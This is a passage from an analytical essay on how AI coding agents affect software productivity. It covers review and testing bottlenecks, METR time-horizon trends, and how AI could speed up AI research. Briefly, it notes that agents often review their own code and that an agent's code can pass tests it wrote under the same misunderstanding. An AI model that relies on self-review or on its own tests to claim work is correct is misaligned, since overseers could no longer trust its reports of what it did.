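That is far below Yegge's 5x per wave, with one wave a year. Even the company that came closest, which had unlimited AI tools and an official target, took ten months to roughly double its output per developer.

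The same figures are also consistent with Kokotajlo's forecast. His inputs imply that coding uplift will rise from 2x to about 6.3x between August 2026 and August 2027, a growth factor of 3.1. For a job that is half coding, total output would grow by a factor of only about 1.3 if extra code cannot replace any other work, or about 1.8 if the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1. Both growth factors are within the range that researchers have measured outside Anthropic.

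## Whether review, testing and planning limit the gain

How much a company gains from faster coding depends on the work done before and after an agent writes the code. A *bottleneck* is a part of the work that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the overall gain. *Pass-through* is the share of a gain in coding output that becomes a gain in finished software. If coding output rises by 30% and finished software by 6%, pass-through is 20%.

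Economists who count finished software find that it reflects little of the gain in coding. But a calculation from Anthropic's code output suggests that the company's researchers have more than doubled their useful output.

### Finished work at 718 companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, followed about 700,000 workers at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. The roughly 300 million events include code changes on GitHub, meetings, and tasks in Jira, a program that teams use to track their work. Chen and Stratton could therefore see both how much code a company wrote and whether it finished the work the code was for.

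Companies adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared changes at early adopters with changes at companies that adopted later or not at all. The comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed in similar ways without AI. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because when a company adopts AI depends partly on how long security checks, legal approval and trials take, which should have little to do with how fast the company is growing.

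| Measure | Effect of AI assistants | Effect of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%, could be chance | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, could be chance | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | No detectable rise | No detectable rise |

A task counts as finished once its code is running in the live product. Companies that adopted agents finished slightly more tasks and slightly more whole projects, but the differences could be due to chance, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Any rise was therefore at most 40% as large as the gain in lines of code, or about half as large as the gain in pull requests. Companies might have finished fewer but larger tasks, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found that the average predicted time did not change.

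This is strong evidence against full pass-through, but even people who expect large gains from AI would predict a small rise here. If coding is 35% of the work, making it 30% faster speeds up the whole job by 9% under Amdahl's law, and 30% more code raises output by 10% with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Both figures are within the 12% limit, so the result is consistent with both assumptions, even though they lead to very different forecasts once coding becomes ten times faster.

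### The evidence that review is the bottleneck

In code review, a colleague reads a proposed change and approves it or asks for corrections. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that reviewers had more changes to read and that each one took more work.

The study's abstract gives no sizes for these effects. Cross (2026) reports in a news article, *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents*, that review time rose 49% and that formal requests for changes nearly doubled from 13%. The economists have since extended their data to August 2026. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) interprets the new version as further evidence that developers cannot review code as fast as AI produces it.

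Slower review explains late delivery better than it explains flat output. If every change eventually passes review, a queue delays tasks but doesn't reduce how many a company finishes per month. For output to stay flat, unreviewed changes must pile up, reviewers must reject more changes, or each task must require more changes than before.

Jellyfish, commenting on an earlier version of the study, suggested other possible explanations. Engineers may spend the time they save on extra testing or cleaning up old code, and cautious companies may use AI mainly for low-risk work. Companies may also have used some of the gain to shrink their teams. Chen and Stratton detected no change in engineering jobs, but they could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

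The study probably understates how much agents help the people who use them, because it counts a company as an adopter even if only some of its engineers use the tool. The data in the August version also end in March 2026, so they provide little evidence about the stronger models released that spring and summer.

### How the gain shrinks on the way to a release

A second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), measures the gain at each stage of production using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compares their output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A *release* is a packaged version of a program that the developer publishes for others to use.

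| Output per developer | Code completion | Interactive agents | All tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3x | 8.4x | 17.3x |
| Commits | 1.4x | 2.1x | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 1.1x | 1.7x | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x |

The last column also includes agents that work unattended, except in the row for releases, which those agents could not publish. The gain in releases is about one sixth of the gain in commits. If coding is 35% of the work and sped up by the same factor as commits, 2.8x, Amdahl's law would give a 1.29x increase in releases, and an elasticity of substitution of 1 would give 1.43x. The observed 1.3x is closer to Amdahl's law.

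Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of only 0.25 from how the gain from code completion shrinks at each stage. By their figures, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if people put the same effort into everything else. The model fitted to code completion would predict about 20% more pull requests from interactive agents, but the actual rise was 65% because agents also do some of the later work. The economists conclude that the bottleneck is moving closer to the finished product, and that more of the gain in coding may reach releases as tools take over later stages.

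The estimates are less certain than the sample size suggests. People often adopt a tool as they start a busy period, which makes the tool look more effective than it is. The economists checked for this with Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found that developers who adopted it made 23% more commits in the long run. The effect on releases also varied between agents. It was 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's interactive agent.

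Counting releases can also hide a gain, because a project that publishes a new version every month can put twice as much into each one without publishing more often. Chen and Stratton avoided this problem by counting finished tasks, and they also found little pass-through.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Thomas Kwa made a much higher estimate in July 2026, starting from the eightfold rise in code merged per person at Anthropic. Kwa asked how much more research that code would support if AI did not speed up the rest of a researcher's job.

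Economists answer such questions with a *production function*, a formula that gives total output from the amounts of its inputs. Let C be the amount of code, N the amount of other work, such as thinking and communicating, and b the share of time that went into coding before AI. Measure C and N so that both have the same value before AI. Total output is then

Y = [b × C^ρ + (1 − b) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

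Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is zero under Amdahl's law and higher if extra code can replace other work. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes

Y = C^b × N^(1 − b).

With this elasticity, researchers do best to keep the same split of their time when coding gets faster, so N stays the same. If the amount of code grows by a factor M, the uplift U is the new output divided by the old:

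U = (M × C)^b × N^(1 − b) / (C^b × N^(1 − b)) = M^b.

Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time, so b = 0.5. Eight times as much code then gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8x.

### Why the elasticity barely matters at 8x

Nobody knows the true elasticity, but Kwa found that it hardly changes the result. This is because he starts from how much code researchers produce, which already reflects how they choose to spend their time.

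If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster will spend less time coding and more time on everything else. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must have become far more than eight times as fast. If extra code is a good substitute, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller gain in speed is enough. The two effects nearly cancel:

| Elasticity | Coding speed needed for 8x code | Share of time spent coding | Uplift |
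|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The table also gives a reason to doubt very low elasticities. Kwa thinks it is reasonable to assume that coding at Anthropic is less than 23 times as fast as before and still takes more than 17% of people's time. Together, these assumptions imply an elasticity of at least 0.5. At an elasticity of zero, code output could not have more than doubled, because researchers would have had no use for more.

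However, the result is this stable only because of a coincidence. When σ is close to 1, a small change Δσ changes the logarithm of the uplift by about

b(1 − b) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × Δσ.

The part in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, or M is about 7.4. Anthropic's 8x happens to be very close to that. If code output doubled three more times, to 64x, the uplift would be 3.8x with an elasticity of 0.5 but 17x with an elasticity of 2. The calculation is therefore useful for estimating today's gain, but not for predicting how far productivity would rise if the amount of code kept growing.

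### How the calculation could fail

The 8x figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Correcting for the wordiness of AI code lowers it to about 4.4x and the uplift to 2.1x. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. The uplift is then 2.3x to 2.7x with the full 8x, and 1.8x to 2.1x after the correction for wordiness.

Barely useful code is harder to correct for. The formula already assumes that each extra piece of code adds less value than the one before, but some code may be worth far less than the formula implies. Kwa considers a case in which AI makes people over 20 times as fast at writing code that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal.

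The formula also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. If they write code for other reasons, such as fun or company policy, an increase in code is no longer evidence that the extra code was worth writing. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI makes coding easier.

Nate Rush, who also worked on METR's first trial, thinks these problems may be large enough to defeat the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains has very little value, the real increase in code is roughly 2.5x and the uplift is only 1.6x. Kwa still thinks an uplift above 2x is likely and considers 2.5x a reasonable central estimate. AI may also help with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the original 2.8x uplift would become 3.2x.

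The GitHub data give Rush's objection some support. Developers with interactive agents changed 8.4 times as many lines as before, almost the same increase as at Anthropic. Kwa's formula would give them an uplift of 2.9x, but they made only 2.1 times as many commits and published 1.2 times as many releases. Research at Anthropic is different because a researcher can often use a program without publishing it. Even so, lines of code can rise eightfold while finished software rises much less.

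Inflated line counts could also explain part of the disagreement about elasticity. If code output truly rose 2.5x, Demirer and colleagues' value of 0.25 would require researchers to code only about six times as fast, which is believable, and the uplift would be about 1.9x. Both elasticities could also be right, because one concerns a researcher's whole job and the other concerns each step from a line of code to a release.

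AI companies are also limited by computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of AI progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and computing power to the power of 0.45. Making researchers 2.8 times as productive would then make progress only about 1.8 times as fast. This may be why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace.

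### Removing one bottleneck after another

These estimates mostly ask what happens when AI speeds up coding and leaves other work alone. But AI might take over other parts of the job later. Suppose a project takes 100 hours: 35 for coding, 30 for review and testing, 15 for coordination, and 20 for deciding what to build. If AI removes the first three parts in turn, productivity rises like this:

| Part that AI takes over | Human hours left | Gain from this step | Total gain |
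|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 65 | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| Review and testing | 35 | 1.9x | 2.9x |
| Coordination | 20 | 1.75x | 5x |

Automating coordination saves only 15 hours, compared with 35 for coding, but it raises productivity by a larger proportion because so little other work remains. Productivity can therefore jump repeatedly even though each tool affects only one part of the job. This is the best reply to the argument that better AI must bring smaller and smaller gains.

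The total gain still cannot exceed 5x while people take 20 hours to decide what to build. Yegge expected a 5x gain from a single wave.

In practice, AI may speed up a part of the work instead of removing it. If it made each of the three parts ten times as fast, the total gain would be 3.6x. AI can also make a bottleneck worse. If code from agents needed 50% more review and testing, those 30 hours would become 45, and removing all of the coding would bring a gain of only 1.25x.

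### How much code review AI has taken over

The first step in the example is well under way, and companies have begun the second. At the company that set out to double its pull requests, He and colleagues found that the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by moving review to AI:

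| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically. Human review remained slow where it still took place. Pull requests the company had labelled AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of the same size by the same author.

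Quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These crude measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to modify in a few years, but they suggest that a company can relieve much of the review bottleneck by having people read less of its code.

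AI reviewers find errors that people miss. Anthropic has Claude check every proposed code change, and tested how well this would have worked on past failures of its claude.ai website. Skilled engineers had missed the bugs behind those failures, and Claude would have caught about a third of them before release. Anthropic still expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with the code that Claude writes.

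AI review does not seem to have solved the problem elsewhere. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI, so the tools may still help. The developers found it more helpful when their organisation gave them time for review, authors dealt with problems before submitting code, and reviewers concentrated on the most important questions.

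Reviewers at Meta are also under pressure. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose 51% in a year, while the amount of code in each change that a person submitted roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

Surveys have found that review has become a problem, though companies that sell a solution often pay for these surveys. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a poll of 377 engineers and managers sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Of the respondents, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code. At 47% of respondents' organisations, agents reviewed their own code.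 An agent that misunderstood a request when writing the code may well misunderstand it again when reviewing the code.

Jellyfish says 18 of its engineers more than doubled their pull requests after it turned on AI review for them. The group is small, and the company warns that more pull requests do not necessarily mean more productivity.

Some teams want to remove human review altogether. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, describes the "software factory", in which nobody writes or reads the code and automatic checks determine whether it is accepted. She adds that most teams aren't starting from scratch, so people and agents have to work on the same code, which is harder. How much review a company can automate therefore depends partly on how good the AI is, how much old code the company has and how much harm a mistake would do.

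### Testing and deciding what to build

Tests run automatically, but more code means more tests to run and more failures to investigate. CircleCI, which builds and tests software for other companies, has data on 28 million test and build runs. According to O'Reilly, the data show much activity on the separate copies of the code where developers try out changes, but flat or declining throughput on the main version. Fiona Fung, who manages engineers working on Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team down any more, and that verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks.

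Fung's remark shows that automating the writing of tests is only part of the job. If an agent misunderstands what the user wanted, its code can still pass a test it wrote, because both are based on the same misunderstanding. Somebody still has to decide what the software should do, and that last part of the example limits the gain to 5x.

Andrew Ng, who teaches AI at Stanford, calls this the "product management bottleneck". He writes in his lecture slides that AI makes prototypes ten times faster to build but production software perhaps only 50% faster, so teams now wait for product managers to gather feedback and choose what to build next. He sees companies employing fewer engineers per product manager, in some cases only one. This fits the example, in which deciding what to build rises from 20% to 31% of the human work once AI does the coding. Hiring more product managers can get products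 out sooner, but it doesn't raise output per person.

Easier coding may also make people worse at choosing what to build. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that product managers used to select ideas carefully because engineering time was expensive. Now that anyone can turn an idea into code, he says, review is the only filter left. Gill has a product to sell, but if he is right, faster coding could add to reviewers' work without producing more useful software.

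Some evidence suggests that AI can help with decisions too. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement overall. The company says that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals. But AI could raise the limit without making the decisions alone. If it helped people decide what to build in 10 hours instead of 20, the maximum gain in the example would rise from 5x to 10x.

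## Whether the models will keep improving at the present pace

Review, testing and product decisions will keep limiting the gain unless the models get better at them, and every forecast of fast change assumes they will. The main evidence for that assumption is METR's measurements of time horizon, which has grown exponentially since 2019 and faster in recent years. However, METR built the measure on tasks that a program can score, and the newest models can do most of them.

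### How METR measures time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. AI agents then attempt each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a human needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that chance is one half.

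Let t be the human time and h the 50% time horizon. The curve then amounts to

odds of success = (h/t)^k,

where the odds are the number of successes per failure, and k sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. At t = h the odds are 1, which is a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so the 80% time horizon is h/4^(1/k).

METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the first figure was exactly 16 hours, k is about 0.85, and the model would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of up to about half an hour. That half-hour figure is more relevant than the 16-hour one to a programmer who wants to hand over work without checking it.

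### A doubling time that fell from seven months to four

When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had already put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

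Over five years, the difference between seven months and four is enormous. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. This table extends both trends from there, counting 40 hours to a week and 2,000 to a year:

| Date | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | 2.4 weeks | 1 week |
| February 2028 | 19 weeks | 3 weeks |
| February 2029 | 3 years | 11 weeks |
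| February 2031 | 200 years | 2.3 years |

METR can no longer follow the trend with its old tasks. It calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. In June METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly from information from Anthropic. In November METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models are still improving quickly at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

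The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could put every horizon off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

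But some doublings of the time horizon may represent more progress than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

That may explain why the examples Anthropic uses to show that progress is accelerating suggest a slowdown when taken alone. The length of task its models could complete rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that. It doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. The first year's increase also crossed the easy stretch that Fithian identified. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show how much the estimated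 pace depends on the starting date.

*METR Time Horizons* lists a slowdown as one of several possibilities and plots a scenario in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026. The case for a slowdown is that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, but once this uses a large share of total computing power, it can grow only as fast as that total. The argument is sound, but the slowdown has not shown up. METR found that AI progress at Anthropic since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before.

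### What a longer horizon means for ordinary work

A 16-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone, since agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. It doesn't mean that an agent can do two days of a typical engineer's work. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, and someone who knows the code would be faster. The tasks also come with complete instructions, and agents succeed substantially less often when people judge the result as a whole than when a program scores it.

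Data from inside AI companies suggest a wide gap between models' time horizons on METR's tasks and on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that the best model in September 2026 would have an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. He used its benchmark scores because METR had no direct measurement. He estimated that the 80% time horizon on real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap comes from comparing the best model anywhere with the models those two companies used. When Naam matched the models, the ratio of the METR horizon to the real-work horizon fell from 133 to 33 for OpenAI and from 177 to 41 for Google.

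Impossible tasks could account for some of the rest, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of the tasks at a company were impossible because the request was wrong or something was missing. The agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With k at 0.85, that alone would cut the 80% time horizon to about a fifth.

The OpenAI figures also suggest that length matters less in real work than on METR's tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Success therefore falls only from 80% to 46% as tasks grow from 12 minutes to about three hours, which makes k about 0.6. The kind of task made a bigger difference than its length, since agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding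 for inference software, which runs a finished model for its users.

Benchmarks are therefore a good guide to the direction of progress, but not to how much work a company can hand over to AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though two of them led its capabilities index.

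### Why agents can do months of work when they can check it

On some software tasks, agents go far beyond METR's figures. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives Greenblatt's explanation, which concerns tasks that need no new ideas and whose results are easy to test. He estimated that, as of March 2026, the 50% time horizon on these tasks was between a month and several years. That is at least about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected it to be four times longer.

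An agent can write a set of tests, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and repeat this for days. It will make bad choices, but the tests expose many of them before they do lasting damage. Easy checking also helps during training, because the company training a model can automatically reward it for correct answers. Greenblatt thinks the agent's ability to check its own work matters more than this automatic reward. In his view, tasks that only the company can score during training are much closer in difficulty to tasks that nobody can score easily than to tasks the agent can check itself.

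He tried this on two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. One program beat a commercial competitor in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and poor code. On a hard AI research task, the agents made only a few days' to just over a week's progress, mostly because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue.

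Greenblatt expects the 50% time horizon on easily checked tasks to grow faster than exponentially. An agent that notices and repairs every mistake can eventually finish a task of any length, so beyond some point each doubling should be easier than the last. He expected the 50% time horizon to reach years to decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% time horizon to reach only hours or days.

### Two large rewrites

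The best-known successes of 2026 were rewrites of programs that already worked. Sumner moved about 535,000 lines of Bun to Rust in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust, written in about three and a half months at about 7,500 lines a day. One engineer did most of the work with support from a team. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

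GitHub's engineer, like Sumner, could judge the new program by whether it behaved like the old one. Bun runs JavaScript, so a tester can run the same script in both versions and compare the results. Rust, the new language, also helps because its compiler catches many common memory errors. The software around an agent is harder to compare across versions, since a language model may answer the same request differently each time. That could be one reason GitHub's rewrite went more slowly, although the two projects differ in many other ways.

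Neither project required anyone to work out what customers wanted, which Ng and others see as the new bottleneck. Tests also can't show whether people will find the new code easy to change in five years. The rewrites are therefore strong evidence of what agents can do with a complete specification, which companies often have when they replace old software but lack when they build a new product.

Better models help when there is a number to improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used either Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5, assigned at random, to try to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. By contrast, Hua found almost no difference in merged pull requests between programmers with Fable 5 and those with an older model.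 The pilot covers only one task, but it supports the idea that a new model adds most where progress is easy to measure.

### Surges or a gradual rise

Forecasts of repeated productivity jumps are more plausible if AI capability also improves in jumps. METR's results have led some people to expect such jumps, because a model family can go from almost never completing a certain kind of task to almost always completing it within a few years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) disputes that AI will overtake workers across the economy in this way. It notes that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, so a surge would take many workers by surprise.

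METR's curve shows how fast such a surge would be. For the success rate on tasks of a fixed length to rise from 5% to 95%, the odds of success must rise 361-fold, from 1:19 to 19:1. This requires the time horizon to grow by a factor of 361^(1/k). With k at 0.85, that takes ten doublings, or 40 months at four months each. With k at 0.6, the value from OpenAI's work, it takes about 14 doublings, or nearly five years.

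The share of a programmer's job that AI can do may rise steadily even if AI's ability at each task surges, because the job contains tasks of many lengths and kinds, and the surges come at different times.

Productivity can still jump while capability rises smoothly. If an agent's success rate goes from 80% to 95%, it fails a quarter as often, so one person can look after roughly four times as many agents. By METR's curve with k at 0.85, that improvement takes less than a year. This pattern gives some support to Yegge's waves, though only for people whose main job is to rescue agents that fail.

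Individual models sometimes beat the trend by a wide margin. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, made when Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. But some apparent jumps come from the timing of releases. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos, but that data that include its unreleased models show a sustained acceleration.

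### How AI speeds up AI research

If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, the pace of improvement may itself rise. The rough formula from Greenblatt that Kwa applied to Anthropic can be written as

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Labour here means how many times faster the company's researchers work, and compute is the computing power they have for experiments and training, relative to the starting level. If AI makes researchers 3.5 times as fast and compute stays the same, research goes 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2 times as fast. Tripling compute multiplies the result by another 3^0.45 ≈ 1.6:

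| Labour | Research speed, compute unchanged | Research speed, compute tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1x | 1.6x |
| 2x | 1.5x | 2.4x |
| 3.5x | 2x | 3.3x |
| 10x | 3.5x | 5.8x |
| 100x | 12.6x | 20.6x |

The formula can also be used to estimate researchers' productivity from the speed of progress. Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's November report that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. For that, researchers would have to be 1.7^(1/0.55) ≈ 2.6 times as productive, which is close to the 2.5x that Kwa had considered reasonable in July based on code output. The two estimates come from largely different evidence, so their agreement makes both more believable.

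Whether the loop speeds up depends on how hard each improvement is to find. Doubling labour makes research 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast. If the next doubling of labour needs as much research as the last, it will take about two thirds as long, and the one after that will take even less time. If each doubling needs more than 1.46 times as much research as the one before, progress will slow down unless compute keeps growing.

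*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates three links in this loop: better models add research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. On the second, he takes the speedup of about 2x at Anthropic as evidence that a shortage of compute is not cancelling most of the benefit of extra labour. It could still do so later, which he thinks was always the more plausible objection. He also sees some evidence that the third link is stronger than he had thought, because reinforcement learning made progress easier for a time.

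The evidence behind the 2x figure is hard for outsiders to judge. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of what METR had found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. The 2x figure surprised people who had studied the question closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

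### Whether research judgement is improving

The loop would slow down if AI could run experiments but not choose which ones to run. In March, Greenblatt wrote that AI had poor judgement in many fields and that its judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks. He thought AI was at least several years away from using expensive computing resources more efficiently than the best human experts, because that would take research taste as good as theirs.

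A test published seven months later suggests that this was too cautious. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that they first matched the best expert attempts around the middle of 2026.

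Two results from Anthropic support the same conclusion. On its test of research decisions, Mythos Preview scored 64% in April 2026, up from 51% for the company's best model of November 2025. In another project, Claude agents worked on how to train a strong model under a weaker supervisor. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents used 800 hours in total and about $18,000 of compute, but their method did not carry over well to full-scale models.

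All of these tests eventually had an outcome to compare with, and models do much worse without one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step forward on tasks that a program can check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

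Anthropic replies that AI research rarely depends on brilliant ideas. It says most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that people can supply the few ideas that matter. Greenblatt agrees that fast engineers with only moderate taste would speed up AI research a lot. Software development outside AI companies may depend more on the skill the models lack, since no benchmark measures whether customers will like a product. But models can improve at unclear problems too. On the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude.

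### What could slow the models down

Computing power is the most obvious limit. In a 2025 conversation at Epoch AI, Sevilla and Edelman discussed why growth in the compute used for the largest training runs might slow from about 5x a year to 2.5x or 3x, mainly because companies would stop making the runs longer. In July 2026 Kwa estimated that compute was growing 3x a year. If that fell to 2x, researchers' productivity would have to grow by an extra factor of 1.4 each year to keep research at the same pace. That is conceivable, since METR's survey found that the value of technical workers' output with AI was growing about 1.5x a year. But a chip shortage would slow progress more than this calculation suggests, because larger training runs also improve models directly.

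Electricity could run short before chips do. Anthropic names energy and the expansion of power grids as possible constraints but gives no figure. It thinks a stall is unlikely because everything it can measure has followed the same curve so far. This is weak reassurance, since a power shortage might not affect the curve until a company ran into it. Sevilla and Edelman expected the largest training runs at the end of the decade to use about a thousand times as much compute as those of 2025. That requires growth of roughly 4x a year for five years, which is faster than the slower pace they had just discussed.

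Money has been less of a constraint than they feared. They thought AI companies would struggle to keep tripling their revenue every year but could plausibly double it each year until 2030. A year later, the AI Futures Project was assuming that the leading developer's revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year, and called that a slowdown. Spending inside the companies is growing too. Udinmwen reports that top researchers at OpenAI ran up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs. At that rate, one person would use nearly $6 million of compute in a working year, so the research has to be very valuable to justify it. Such spending will be easier to justify as the price of a given level of capability falls.

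A shortage of training data would probably affect judgement more than coding. Companies can generate new programming exercises and score the answers with tests, but good examples of difficult decisions are scarce. Greenblatt suspects that judgement comes mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. He guesses that pretraining improves two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If so, a skill that depends on pretraining would double every 8 to 12 months instead of every four. The TasteVal results are the best reason to doubt this, at least for AI research.

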